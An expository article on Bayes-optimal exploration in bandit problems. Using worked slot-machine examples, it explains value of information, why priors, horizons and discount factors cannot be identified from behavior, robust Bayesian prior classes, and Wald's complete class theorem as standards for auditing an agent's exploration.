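# Can any exploration behavior be justified as Bayes-optimal? Unidentified priors and the value-of-information standard

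## Bayes-optimal exploration and the value of information

In repeated decisions, exploration means choosing an action partly to learn from its outcome, and exploitation means choosing the action that already looks best. An agent needs both, because exploring is wasted if it never uses what it learns, and it can miss a better option if it never explores. In Bayesian decision theory, the right amount of exploration is exactly the amount that maximizes expected reward, given the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has stopped exploring can therefore be defended on the grounds that, given its beliefs, further information was not worth the reward it would have had to give up. Whether that defense means anything depends on who picks the beliefs, and on whether they pick them before or after seeing the behavior.

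### A known machine and an unknown one

The usual setting is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown payoffs, and sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) traces the problem from a 1933 paper by William Thompson to the 1950s, when Richard Bellman solved the Bayesian version with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision.

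A choice between two machines is enough to illustrate the value of information. The agent has played the first machine long enough to know that it pays one coin on a fraction F of pulls and nothing on the rest. It has never played the second, which also pays one coin or nothing, but at a rate the agent does not know. A pull on the first machine pays F coins on average but gives the agent no new information, while either result from the second is evidence about that machine's payoff rate.

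A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible next action, after every possible history. Examples are "always pull the known machine" and "try the unknown machine, and leave it after two losses in a row".

The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible environments before it has any data. Here the environments differ only in how often the unknown machine pays. After each pull the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each payoff rate by the chance that this rate would have produced the observed outcome, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The result, called the posterior, is the prior for the next pull. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes a convenient family of priors for win-or-loss payoffs, the Beta distributions, which represent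 the agent's belief with two counts. A win adds one to the first count, a loss adds one to the second, and the expected payoff is the first count divided by the sum. If the starting counts are large, a few losses hardly change the expected payoff.

Two more quantities describe how far ahead the agent looks. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. An agent with γ near 1 values distant coins almost as much as the next one, while an agent with γ = 0 values only the next coin.

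### Planning over future beliefs

An agent that updates its estimates after every pull and always plays the machine with the higher estimate learns from experience, but it never chooses an action in order to learn. If its first estimate of the unknown machine is slightly below F, it will never pull that machine, so the estimate will never change.

A Bayes-optimal agent does something else. It treats its own belief as part of the situation it is in, and it plans over how that belief will move. Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, put the point in terms of histories: the agent picks the policy with the highest expected total reward, where the expectation already takes in every posterior the agent might come to hold. For an agent with belief b and n pulls left, the best achievable value obeys a recursive equation:

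Vₙ(b) = maxₐ { r(b, a) + γ · E[ Vₙ₋₁(b′) | b, a ] },  with V₀(b) = 0

Here r(b, a) is the immediate reward the agent expects from action a under its current belief b, and b′ is its belief after seeing the outcome. E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Value is the immediate expected reward plus the discounted expected value of continuing with the updated belief. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it takes a maximizing action at every belief it can reach.

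One solves the equation backward from the last pull. With a single pull left, the agent has no later choice in which to use what it learns, so it takes the machine with the higher expected payoff. With two pulls left, the unknown machine has an advantage beyond its expected payoff, which the known machine lacks. The agent may want to stay with it after a win and can return to the known machine after a loss, so it keeps the benefit of good news and avoids most of the loss from bad news. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a three-pull game of this kind and stresses that exploration follows from the equation itself, without an added bonus for novelty.

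Exact solutions are rare outside small problems because the number of beliefs to plan for multiplies with each further step. *EUBRL* (2025) notes that agents generally have to approximate. Bandits with independent arms, an endless horizon and discounting are an exception. In 1979 John Gittins proved that the agent can act optimally by computing one number for each arm separately and always playing the arm with the largest. *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains the idea as a comparison between an uncertain option and a deterministic one. An arm's index is the guaranteed payment per pull at which the agent would be indifferent between the arm and the payment.

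A Bayes-optimal policy performs best on average over the environments that the prior covers, weighted by the prior, but it need not be the best in any particular environment. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists the contrary belief among the myths of the field and reports scenarios in which other designs collect more successes. Anyone who calls a policy Bayes-optimal should therefore state the prior.

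### The value of information as a standard

The value equation contains the worth of learning, and a small rearrangement isolates it. Compare the future of an agent that updates on the next outcome with the future of the same agent had it seen nothing and kept its present belief b:

VOIₙ(b, a) = γ · ( E[ Vₙ₋₁(b′) | b, a ] − Vₙ₋₁(b) )

This difference is the value of information of action a, the expected gain in later reward from what the action would reveal. It is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the outcome and act as it would have without it. It is zero when no possible outcome would give the agent reason to change a later choice, however much the outcome might shift its beliefs.

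Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, use a broader version, which measures the value of observation over the whole task. It is the value of an agent that uses every observation minus the value of one that ignores them all until the end. They trace the concept to Ronald Howard's 1966 work. The one-step version suits an audit better, because the dispute is usually about a particular pull the agent declined to make.

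For the two machines the definition leads straight to a rule. The known machine teaches nothing, so its value of information is zero. Write m for the expected payoff of the unknown machine under the current belief. Substituting into the value equation and cancelling the common term, one finds that the agent does better to pull the unknown machine exactly when

VOIₙ(b, unknown) > F − m

The right-hand side is the number of coins the agent expects to give up by not playing the safe machine this time. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge whether an agent gave up exploring too soon, can turn the inequality into a standard: a fall in exploration is acceptable when the information forgone is worth less than the reward the agent would expect to give up to get it. The same principle applies with several unknown machines, but every pull then gives the agent information, so the auditor has to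 compare total values.

The value-of-information standard is sound as reasoning, and it corrects the natural mistake of treating a decline in exploration as a defect. A competent agent should explore less over time, because its posterior narrows as evidence comes in and a shrinking horizon leaves less time to use what it might learn. Under discounting, a Bayes-optimal agent may even stop learning permanently while it is wrong about which machine is better. The 2019 survey of the two-armed problem credits this result to Michael Rothschild (1974) and, in more general form, to Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai (2000). Without discounting, the corresponding index rule does lead to complete learning, as F. P. Kelly showed in 1981. An auditor who sees an agent settle permanently on the worse machine therefore can't conclude from that alone that the agent made an error.

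The trouble starts with the inputs. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give a stripped-down case in which every term is in view. Suppose that the unknown machine either always pays or never pays, that the agent gives probability ψ to the good case, with ψ below F, and that one pull settles the matter. The pull costs F − ψ in expected immediate payoff. With probability ψ it uncovers a machine that beats the safe one by 1 − F on every later pull. Exploring therefore pays when

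W · ψ(1 − F) > F − ψ,  where W = γ + γ² + … + γᴺ

and N is the number of pulls that remain after the test. (Tannira and Bettencourt let N run to infinity, which makes W equal to γ/(1 − γ).)

The auditor can observe F but not the agent's ψ, γ and N. If the agent does not try the unknown machine, the auditor learns only that the left-hand side does not exceed the right, which is one inequality in three unknowns. A pessimistic prior, a steep discount or a short horizon can each satisfy it. The discount and horizon enter only through W, so the auditor cannot use this one refusal to tell them apart. Even if an experimenter announces the number of rounds, the agent may plan over fewer.

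There are shortcuts to the calculation, but they all need the same inputs. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe one by Richard Dearden and others, the value of perfect information. This is how much the agent's choice would improve on average if a single trial revealed the true long-run worth of an action. No real trial reveals more than that, so if even this figure is below the cost in the two-machine case, an auditor doesn't need to solve the full equation to excuse the agent for not exploring. The auditor still needs the agent's own beliefs to compute the average.

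### Whether some prior fits, and whether only one does

Rationalizability and identification are easy to confuse. Observed behavior is rationalizable if at least one permitted combination of the hidden inputs (prior, horizon and discount factor) makes it Bayes-optimal. That combination is identified if the behavior and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely.

*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (De Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) studies when an analyst can rationalize an agent's actions, knowing the payoffs but neither the agent's prior nor the information the agent received along the way. Showing that a sequence of actions is rationalizable takes one prior and one account of the incoming information that together justify it, while showing that it is not requires ruling out every such combination. The paper assumes that information arrives regardless of what the agent does, so its result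 does not cover exploration, in which actions affect what the agent learns. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) extends the result to information that depends on the agent's own past actions.

If the prior is unrestricted, any policy in a bandit problem can be justified as Bayes-optimal. Suppose the agent is certain that the unknown machine pays at exactly F, the same rate as the known machine. No run of wins or losses can change that belief, so both machines always have the same expected payoff and every policy is Bayes-optimal. The dogmatic prior can even make a chosen policy strictly preferred, by assigning zero reward forever after any departure from it. An agent that never tries the unknown machine can therefore be said to have "explored optimally, given its beliefs", and so can one that pulls it ten thousand times without a win. Since no behavior could make this claim false,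 it carries no information about how well the agent explores.

Identification can fail much less severely. The general question is whether two different sets of parameters could produce identical choices. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) addresses it for a model of people who justify their past choices to themselves, in which rich enough choice data determine the parameters up to a change of scale. Beliefs and patience are harder to tell apart. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that an agent who expects rewards to grow slowly behaves just like one who discounts steeply, and they suggest that this is one reason measured discount rates predict so little outside the laboratory.

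Yet a theory can be testable even when its parameters cannot be identified. Consumer choice, which Echenique (2019) surveys in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, is a clear example. Suppose a shopper buys basket A on a day when basket B costs no more, and on another day buys B although A is strictly cheaper. If the shopper always wants a little more of something, no utility function can explain both purchases. Afriat's theorem (1967) generalizes this: a finite record of purchases is consistent with utility maximization if and only if it contains no such reversal, direct or through a chain of intermediate baskets. Many utility functions fit any record that passes this test, so the data do not identify the shopper's own, but the theory is still testable because some records fail.

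The same can hold for the two machines. Suppose the auditor and the agent's designer agree in advance on the horizon, the discount factor and a short list of permitted priors, all optimistic enough about the unknown machine to make an early trial worthwhile. An agent that refuses the trial then fails, because no prior on the list justifies refusing. The auditor doesn't need to know which of these priors an agent holds, and making the trial wouldn't reveal it.

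Bayes-optimality can be too permissive a standard even when behavior fully identifies the agent's prior. Suppose each policy is Bayes-optimal under exactly one prior in the allowed set. Observing an agent's policy would then identify its prior, but every policy would still meet the standard. An auditor would know which prior to dispute, but would need a criterion beyond Bayes-optimality to call that prior unreasonable.

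## An untried slot machine: prior, horizon and discount as rival explanations

Suppose an agent keeps playing a safe slot machine, which pays 0.52 coins on every pull, and refuses to try a risky one, which pays one coin or nothing. The agent has a Beta(a,b) prior over the risky machine's chance of paying, where a and b are starting counts of wins and losses, so it expects a payoff of m = a/(a + b) per pull. The sum a + b, measured in pseudo-observations, is how firmly the agent holds that expectation. An agent with a Beta(10,10) prior responds to new results as if it had already seen twenty pulls, ten of them wins, even if it has seen none. One win raises the expected payoff to m⁺ = (a + 1)/(a + b + 1).

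The agent plays the safe machine every time and never tries the other. The auditor wants to know whether that was a mistake.

### Two pulls

Suppose the agent has two pulls and gives the second one weight γ. If m is 0.52 or more, the risky machine is at least as good a bet even before counting what the agent would learn, so the interesting case is m below 0.52. Playing safe twice brings 0.52 + 0.52γ. Trying the risky machine first brings m on average. With probability m the agent then sees a success and stays, expecting m⁺ from the second pull. Otherwise it goes back to the safe machine for 0.52. The total is

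m + γ[ m·m⁺ + (1 − m)·0.52 ]

Setting this against the value of playing safe twice and cancelling 0.52γ, one finds that trying the risky machine is worthwhile only if

m[1 + γ(m⁺ − 0.52)] ≥ 0.52

The inequality also fails, as it should, when m⁺ is at or below 0.52. Under the value-of-information standard, the information is worth γm(m⁺ − 0.52), and getting it means giving up 0.52 − m in expected immediate payoff.

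If the prior mean is one half, a trial costs 0.02 coins. The agent's designer can defend the refusal in at least three ways.

| Defense | Prior | γ | Pulls | Value of information | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is impatient | Beta(1,1) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| The agent is already confident | Beta(10,10) | 1 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| The agent plans one pull ahead | Beta(1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |

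Beta(1,1) is the uniform prior, under which every payoff rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It gives m⁺ = 2/3, so the inequality requires γ to be at least 3/11, or about 0.27. A less patient agent may refuse. Under Beta(10,10), a success raises the expected payoff only to 11/21, about 0.524. The left-hand side of the inequality then reaches only 0.502 when γ is 1, so no degree of patience justifies a trial. With a horizon of one pull, the agent takes the 0.52.

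All three agents behave identically. In an endless game with a constant discount factor, watching them for longer wouldn't help us tell them apart, because they learn nothing from the safe machine. On the thousandth pull, each agent's belief is still its prior, and it faces the same choice as on the first.

The designer can also combine a prior with a discount factor γ to justify refusing to try the machine. A Beta(2,2) prior justifies refusal when γ is below 0.5, and a Beta(3,3) prior does so when γ is below about 0.78.

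### Longer games and the Gittins index

For a longer game it is easier to use the Gittins index, the safe payment λ that would leave the agent indifferent between the machines in an endless game with γ below 1. (In the two-pull game with a uniform prior and γ = 1, the corresponding payment is 5/9, about 0.56.)

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes it from a recursion that measures the risky machine relative to the safe payment:

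V(a,b) = max{ m − λ + γ[ m·V(a+1, b) + (1 − m)·V(a, b+1) ], 0 }

The zero stands for retiring to the safe machine. Retirement is permanent because the agent learns nothing from playing the safe machine and so never gains a reason to switch back. The index G(a,b,γ) is the smallest λ for which V(a,b) is zero. To find it by bisection, one guesses λ, computes V(a,b) by working the recursion backward from a distant cutoff, then raises λ if V(a,b) is positive or lowers it if V(a,b) is zero. The agent should try the risky machine if G(a,b,γ) is above 0.52 and may refuse if it is below.

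Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, write the index as a ratio. The agent picks a rule for when to stop playing the machine, and the ratio divides the discounted reward it expects up to that point by the discounted number of pulls it expects to make. The index is the largest ratio that any stopping rule achieves. It exceeds the machine's expected payoff because the agent can stop early after poor results.

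Villar and colleagues print a table of indices for γ = 0.99, and *Gittens Index* (2019), a short explainer on the site Statistics.com, reprints some of Gittins's own values from 1979 for γ = 0.75. For an agent that starts from the uniform prior and sees only losses, the two sources give:

| Losses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index at γ = 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.701 | 0.567 | 0.470 |
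| Index at γ = 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.426 | 0.318 | – |

Against a safe payment of 0.52, both agents try the machine because both indices start above that value. The patient agent gives up if it loses the first three plays, and the less patient one gives up if it loses the first. In an endless game, then, even a discount factor as low as γ = 0.75 can't explain why an agent with a uniform prior would never try the machine.

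The confident prior is also a weaker explanation here. Edwards notes that, for a fixed mean, the index falls as the pseudo-observations increase. In Villar and colleagues' table it drops from 0.870 for Beta(1,1) to 0.650 for Beta(6,6), which is still far above 0.52. An agent with a Beta(10,10) prior and γ = 0.99 should also try the machine, because forty test pulls cost about 0.7 discounted coins and the option to stay with the machine if it turns out well is worth roughly 1.8. But the designer can still justify never trying it by claiming a firmer prior. As the pseudo-observations increase, the index falls toward the mean of one half, so for any γ below 1, some number of them makes never trying optimal again.

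An agent that tries the machine and then quits reveals a little more than one that never tries. Suppose it leaves after exactly k losses in a row. Its index must have been high enough to justify the last pull and low enough to justify leaving:

G(a, b + k − 1, γ) ≥ 0.52 ≥ G(a, b + k, γ)

Earlier losses add no further constraints, because the index was higher then. The auditor has two inequalities for three unknowns, a, b and γ, and many combinations satisfy them. For example, at γ = 0.99, an agent with a Beta(2,2) prior quits after three losses, just as the uniform-prior agent does.

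Even agents whose beliefs differ more than this can behave alike if they also differ in patience. An agent with a Beta(1,3) prior and γ = 0.99 expects the risky machine to pay only a quarter of the time, but it tries the machine because its index is 0.567. It leaves after one loss, when the index falls to 0.470. The uniform-prior agent with γ = 0.75 also leaves after one loss. If the first pull wins, both agents leave after two subsequent losses. Their choices first differ after two wins and three losses, when the Beta(1,3) agent stays, with an index of 0.5225, and the uniform-prior agent leaves. Records that mix wins and losses can therefore rule out particular combinations of prior and discount factor much better than a single losing streak can, which makes it possible to estimate discount factors from data.

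For normally distributed payoffs, we can approximate how much extra uncertainty raises an arm's index as much as extra patience does. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves that as γ approaches 1, the index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about the arm's mean, which is the value the agent thinks the mean falls below with probability γ. That quantile is 2.33 standard deviations above the expected payoff at γ = 0.99 and 3.09 at γ = 0.999. Under this approximation, two agents with these discount factors and the same expected payoff assign the arm the same index if the less patient agent's standard deviation is about a third larger.

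### Impatience or an expected ending

The discount factor is also ambiguous. An agent that discounts by γ behaves exactly like one that doesn't discount but believes the game will end with probability 1 − γ after each pull, so no record of play in this game can distinguish the two.

The proof is short. Number the pulls from 0 and let rₜ be the reward on pull t. Suppose the game ends with probability 1 − γ after each pull, whatever the agent has done and whatever the machines have paid. Pull t then takes place with probability γᵗ. An agent that weights all rewards equally values a policy at

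Σₜ Pr(pull t takes place) · E[rₜ] = Σₜ γᵗ · E[rₜ]

The right-hand side is the value of the same policy to a discounting agent in an endless game. We can multiply the two factors on the left because the game's ending is independent of everything else. This independence also means that the game's continuing is no evidence about the risky machine, so the two agents hold the same beliefs about it after the same results. Because the equality holds for every policy, both agents rank all policies the same way and have the same optimal ones.

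The identity is standard. *Mismatched No More* (2021) proves it by treating the length of the game as a random variable and regrouping the sum, and *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces it to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook. *The Gittins Index* uses it to prove that the index policy is optimal. The proof replaces the discount factor with a chance of stopping, so one argument covers both kinds of problem.

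In the two-pull game, the impatient agent with γ = 0.2 makes the same choices as one that cares about both pulls equally but thinks the second has only a one-in-five chance of happening. More generally, if an agent discounts by δ and expects the game to continue with probability q after each pull, only the product δq affects its choices.

A belief about when the game ends is a belief about the environment, so it belongs to the prior. An auditor who insists on γ = 1 but lets the designer choose any prior over endings therefore gains nothing, since the designer can reproduce any discount factor as a belief that the game may end early. The two explanations still call for different responses, because impatience is a preference, while an expectation that the game will stop may be false. An experimenter could separate them by guaranteeing the second pull and seeing whether the agent now tries the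 risky machine, but this changes the situation and works only if the agent believes the guarantee.

The equivalence depends on a constant chance of ending that the agent knows and cannot influence. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* points out that a single γ may misdescribe games in which the ending depends on the state or the action. An agent might avoid the risky machine because it suspects that the machine will jam and end the session, and a higher γ would not remove that reason. Uncertainty about the rate of ending also breaks the equivalence. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) covers the case in which the agent believes the rate is constant and its belief about the value follows a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β. The probability that the game lasts beyond time t is then (β/(β + t))^α, which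 falls quickly at first and slowly later, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting. Such an agent lowers its estimate of the rate as the game continues, so it might refuse the risky machine at the start and try it fifty pulls later, even if it has learned nothing else. The same experience would give an agent with a constant γ and an endless horizon no reason to switch.

### Declaring the priors in advance

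Suppose the auditor and the designer settle some of this before the agent plays. They agree that both pulls will take place, that γ is 1, and that the prior mean is one half. Only the number of pseudo-observations, n = a + b, remains open. The value of information works out as

1/(4(n + 1)) − 0.01

for n up to 24, and as zero beyond that, because a single success can then no longer lift the expected payoff above 0.52. The trial costs 0.02, so it is worthwhile whenever n is at most 7⅓. If the declared class contains only priors worth seven pseudo-observations or fewer, an agent that refuses has no defense left. The parties don't even need to fix the horizon exactly. In a longer undiscounted game the agent could follow the two-pull plan and then return to the safe machine, so any horizon of at least two pulls gives the same verdict.

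This is a small case of robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst replaces the single prior with a class of priors, then computes the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest over that class. *A robust Bayesian analysis of variable selection under prior ignorance* (2022) takes this approach with Beta priors, varying their parameters to see how much the selected model changes. The auditor would bound the value of information minus the cost of the trial.

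With a prior mean of one half, the class of priors worth 2 to 7 pseudo-observations gives values of information between 0.021 and 0.073. These all exceed the cost of trying the machine, so the agent's designer cannot justify refusing. The class from 8 to 20 gives values between 0.002 and 0.018, which are all below the cost, so the designer cannot justify trying it. The class from 2 to 20 includes priors of both kinds, so the designer can justify either choice.

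Statisticians tend to see a mixed result like this as a weakness of the method. *Posterior Belief Assessment* (2015) objects that a robust analysis leaves it unclear what the analyst should believe unless every prior in the class gives practically the same answer. The objection has less force in an audit, where one suitable prior in the class is enough to excuse the agent.

Beta distributions are also a narrow family, which is a harder problem. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, notes that classes of priors with a few adjustable parameters are easy to compute with and explain but may not allow enough variation. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) makes the stronger claim that such classes build in assumptions about the shape of the prior, especially in its tails, that limited information cannot support.

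One remedy that Pericchi describes is the ε-contamination class, which contains every prior formed by replacing a fraction ε of a base prior with any other distribution. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the range of posterior probabilities over this class. In the two-pull game, let θ be the risky machine's true payoff rate. The plan "try it, stay after a win, leave after a loss" gains θ² + 0.48θ − 0.52 over playing safe twice, which averages 0.053 under the uniform prior. The most damaging contamination puts the whole fraction ε on θ = 0, a machine that never pays, where the plan loses 0.52. The average gain stays positive if ε is below about 0.093. An auditor who starts from the uniform prior can thus let the designer replace nine percent of it and still call refusing the trial a mistake, but at ten percent the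 designer can choose a prior that justifies refusing.

Allowing all priors would remove any suspicion of favoritism, but Pericchi observes that this class usually gives vacuous bounds. In this game, as already seen, every policy can be justified by some prior. Under narrower classes, however, some policies fail for every prior in the class, as Wald's complete class theorem will show.

An auditor judging when an agent quit, and not only whether it started, has to be more careful about which priors to allow, because over a long game the data magnify small differences between priors. For example, if the uniform prior is modified to include a one percent chance that the machine never pays, a hundred straight losses raise that chance to just over one half. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) describes a general tension between stability and learning. Strong constraints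 on the probability that the priors assign to the data keep the conclusions stable but prevent learning, while looser constraints allow learning but make the posterior values fragile.

Someone still has to choose the class of priors. Pericchi reports Berger's criteria, which are that the class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and extensible to problems with more dimensions. These criteria do not specify who should choose. A designer choosing alone can include a prior that excuses the agent, which an auditor choosing alone can leave out. Pericchi also separates a class of reasonable priors, in which each member is believable by itself, from a reasonable class of priors, in which only the overall range matters. An audit needs a class of reasonable priors, because the designer will defend the agent by pointing to one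 member.

The obvious objection, that this replaces an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary set of priors, has some merit. If the prior is still worth two pseudo-observations but its mean is lowered from 0.50 to 0.45, making it Beta(0.9, 1.1), information is worth 0.051 and costs 0.07, so refusing is right. The verdict against the agent depended on the agreed mean as much as on the limit of seven, and the mathematics does not require a mean of one half.

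The declaration lets the parties argue about where the prior came from. A designer who relies on a Beta(10,10) prior is claiming as much confidence as twenty pulls would give, about a machine the agent has never touched, and the auditor can ask for the basis of that claim. The designer may have a good answer, such as records from similar machines. The auditor can also avoid choosing a single cutoff by publishing the whole boundary, which gives the number of pseudo-observations at which refusal becomes defensible for each prior mean and discount factor. Readers who disagree about the right prior can then look up the verdict for their own.

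## Wald's complete class theorem in a ten-round game

The verdicts on the untried slot machine all depended on an agreed limit on the prior, such as a mean of one half or a cap of seven pseudo-observations. An auditor can reject some policies with much less agreement. Even if the parties agree only on a list of possible environments, and the designer may assign any probabilities to them, there may be policies that no prior supports. Wald's complete class theorem shows how to find them.

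The theorem relies on dominance, which compares policies in each environment separately and so needs no prior. One policy dominates another if its average reward is at least as high in every environment and higher in at least one. A policy is undominated, or "admissible" in statistics, if no other policy, including randomized ones, dominates it. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, liken a dominated rule to shame in the philosopher Bernard Williams's sense of falling below a standard one accepts oneself. A designer whose policy is dominated can't object that the auditor holds different beliefs, because the comparison uses only the reward the designer wanted the agent to collect.

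### Two environments and three policies

An agent plays ten rounds without discounting, choosing a safe arm or a risky arm in each. The safe arm always pays 0.5 coins. The risky arm always pays 1 coin in the "good" environment and 0 in the "bad" one, so the agent learns which environment it is in by pulling the risky arm once. A sensible agent then keeps playing the better arm.

| Policy | Total if good | Total if bad |
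|---|---|---|
| Try the risky arm at once | 10 | 4.5 |
| Never try it | 5 | 5 |
| First try it in round five | 8 | 4.5 |

The third agent collects 2 coins from the safe arm in the first four rounds. If the risky arm is good, the agent then earns 6 more. If the risky arm is bad, trying it costs the agent one safe payment, the same as it would have in round one.

Let p be the prior probability of "good". Trying at once is worth 4.5 + 5.5p coins on average, never trying is worth 5, and the delayed trial is worth 4.5 + 3.5p. Trying at once is optimal when p is at least 1/11, and never trying is optimal when p is at most 1/11. The delayed trial is not optimal for any p. It matches trying at once only when p = 0, where never trying is worth half a coin more. Even at p = 1/11, where the delayed trial comes closest to optimal, it is worth 2/11 of a coin less than the best policy.

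By declining a trial in round one, the agent acts as if the probability p of "good" is at most 1/11. With six rounds left, a trial is worthwhile only if p is at least 1/7, so by trying in round five the agent acts as if p is at least that high. The agent learned nothing from the safe arm in between, so no single prior can account for both choices. As with the shopper who reverses a preference between two baskets, the auditor can detect the inconsistency without knowing what the agent believes.

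### Policies as points

We can plot each policy in the table as a point, with its total in the good environment on the horizontal axis and its total in the bad environment on the vertical axis. With k environments, each policy is a point with k coordinates.

An agent can also mix two policies by tossing a weighted coin before the first round to choose which one to follow. In each environment, the mixture's average reward is the weighted average of the two policies' average rewards, so its point lies on the line segment between theirs. The points for mixtures of all the available policies therefore form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Because the game has finitely many rounds, actions and outcomes, there are finitely many policies that don't randomize, so the set has finitely many corners.

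In the ten-round game, this set is a four-sided figure. Two of its corners are the policies of trying at once, at (10, 4.5), and never trying, at (5, 5). The other two corners are dominated policies. Playing the risky arm in every round gives (10, 0), and trying it at once, then leaving after a win and staying after a loss, gives (5.5, 0). The undominated policies are the first two and every mixture of them, and they form the upper right edge of the figure.

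A policy that no non-random policy dominates can still be dominated by a mixture, as *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2017) illustrates with a diagram. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before round five to decide whether to try the risky arm at all. This policy earns 6.5 on average if the arm is good and 4.75 if it is bad. Trying the arm at once earns less in the bad environment, and never trying it earns less in the good one, so neither dominates the coin toss. But tossing the coin before round one earns 7.5 and 4.75, so it dominates the later toss.

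### The theorem and its converse

For finitely many environments and a finite horizon, the theorem states that every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. The argument has three steps:

1. Take an undominated policy and mark off the region of points that would dominate it. No available policy lies in that region, and both the region and the set of available points are convex.
2. Two convex sets that do not overlap can always be separated by a straight line, or by its higher-dimensional counterpart, a hyperplane. The line's equation assigns a weight to each environment. No weight can be negative, because the dominating region extends without limit toward higher rewards in every environment.
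3. Divide the weights by their sum. They now add up to one, so they form a prior, and the policy has the highest weighted average of any available policy.

Rougier runs the construction in the other direction, starting from a fixed prior. He draws a line of points with the same average reward under that prior and slides it until it just touches the available set. The prior sets the line's slope. He counts losses where this game counts rewards, so his line approaches from the lower left. In the ten-round game, the line touches only the corner for never trying if p is below 1/11, and only the corner for trying at once if p is between 1/11 and 1. At exactly 1/11, it lies along the whole upper right edge. At p = 1, it is vertical and touches every point with a total of 10 in the good environment, including the corner for always playing the risky arm.

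If an agent follows one of the two policies without mixing, the auditor learns only that its p, if it has one, lies on one side of 1/11. Mixing the two policies is optimal under only one prior, so the auditor can identify p exactly when the agent mixes them.

The converse needs an extra condition. If a policy is Bayes-optimal under a prior that gives every environment positive probability, it is undominated, because a dominating policy would earn at least as much in every environment and more in at least one, and so would have a higher average under that prior. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, quote an older theorem for the other direction. With finitely many environments, and finitely many policies plus their mixtures, every undominated policy is optimal under some prior that gives every environment positive probability.

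The second "finitely many" is easy to overlook. Suppose a coin always lands heads or always lands tails, and an agent must announce a probability of heads. Its penalty is the squared distance between that number and the truth (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Announcing zero is undominated, since any other number gets a larger penalty if the coin lands tails. But announcing zero is optimal only for an agent certain of tails, because an agent that gives heads any positive probability does best to announce that probability. With infinitely many possible announcements, the set has a curved boundary, and the touching line at the end of the curve can run parallel to an axis. This cannot happen in the ten-round game because its set has corners instead.

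Abraham Wald showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) that, under weak conditions, every policy that is not Bayes-optimal under any prior can be replaced by one that is Bayes-optimal under some prior and does at least as well in every environment. A class of policies is complete if every policy outside it is dominated by one inside it, hence the theorem's name. An auditor who objects to a policy can therefore propose a better one. For the delayed trial, the better policy is to try at once, which earns no less if the arm is bad and two more coins if it is good.

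### What passing and failing mean

The theorem covers only undominated policies, so it does not show that every policy is Bayes-optimal. The delayed trial, for example, is not Bayes-optimal under any prior on the two environments.

*On Experiments* (2025) also makes a milder mistake. It states the theorem as "admissible if and only if there exists a prior" under which the rule is Bayes, without requiring the prior to be positive. The "if" direction is false. An agent that plays the risky arm in every round, even after losing, is Bayes-optimal if it is certain that the arm is good, because it then expects never to lose. But trying the risky arm in the first round and leaving after a loss earns the same 10 in the good environment and 4.5 instead of 0 in the bad one. A designer who may use priors with zeros can therefore justify a dominated policy as Bayes-optimal.

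A theorem in Duanmu and Roy's *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) gives the correct condition for a policy to be optimal under some prior, including priors that assign zero probability to some environments. When the set of environments is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and average rewards vary continuously across it, a policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior exactly when no other policy beats it by a fixed margin in every environment. A finite list of environments satisfies both assumptions. The stubborn agent meets the condition because no policy beats it in the good environment. The delayed trial fails because an agent that tries at once with probability 7/11, and otherwise never tries, earns 2/11 of a coin more in both environments. That margin equals the delayed trial's shortfall under its most favorable prior.

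Rougier warns that an undominated rule need not dominate a given dominated one, so a rule that fails the test can still do better in some cases than one that passes. Never trying the risky arm is undominated and the delayed trial is dominated, yet if the risky arm is good, the delayed agent earns 8 coins and the agent that never tries earns 5. This is a problem for an auditor worried about too little exploration, because the agent that explores least passes. Never trying fails only if the auditor restricts the prior, for example by requiring p to be above 1/11.

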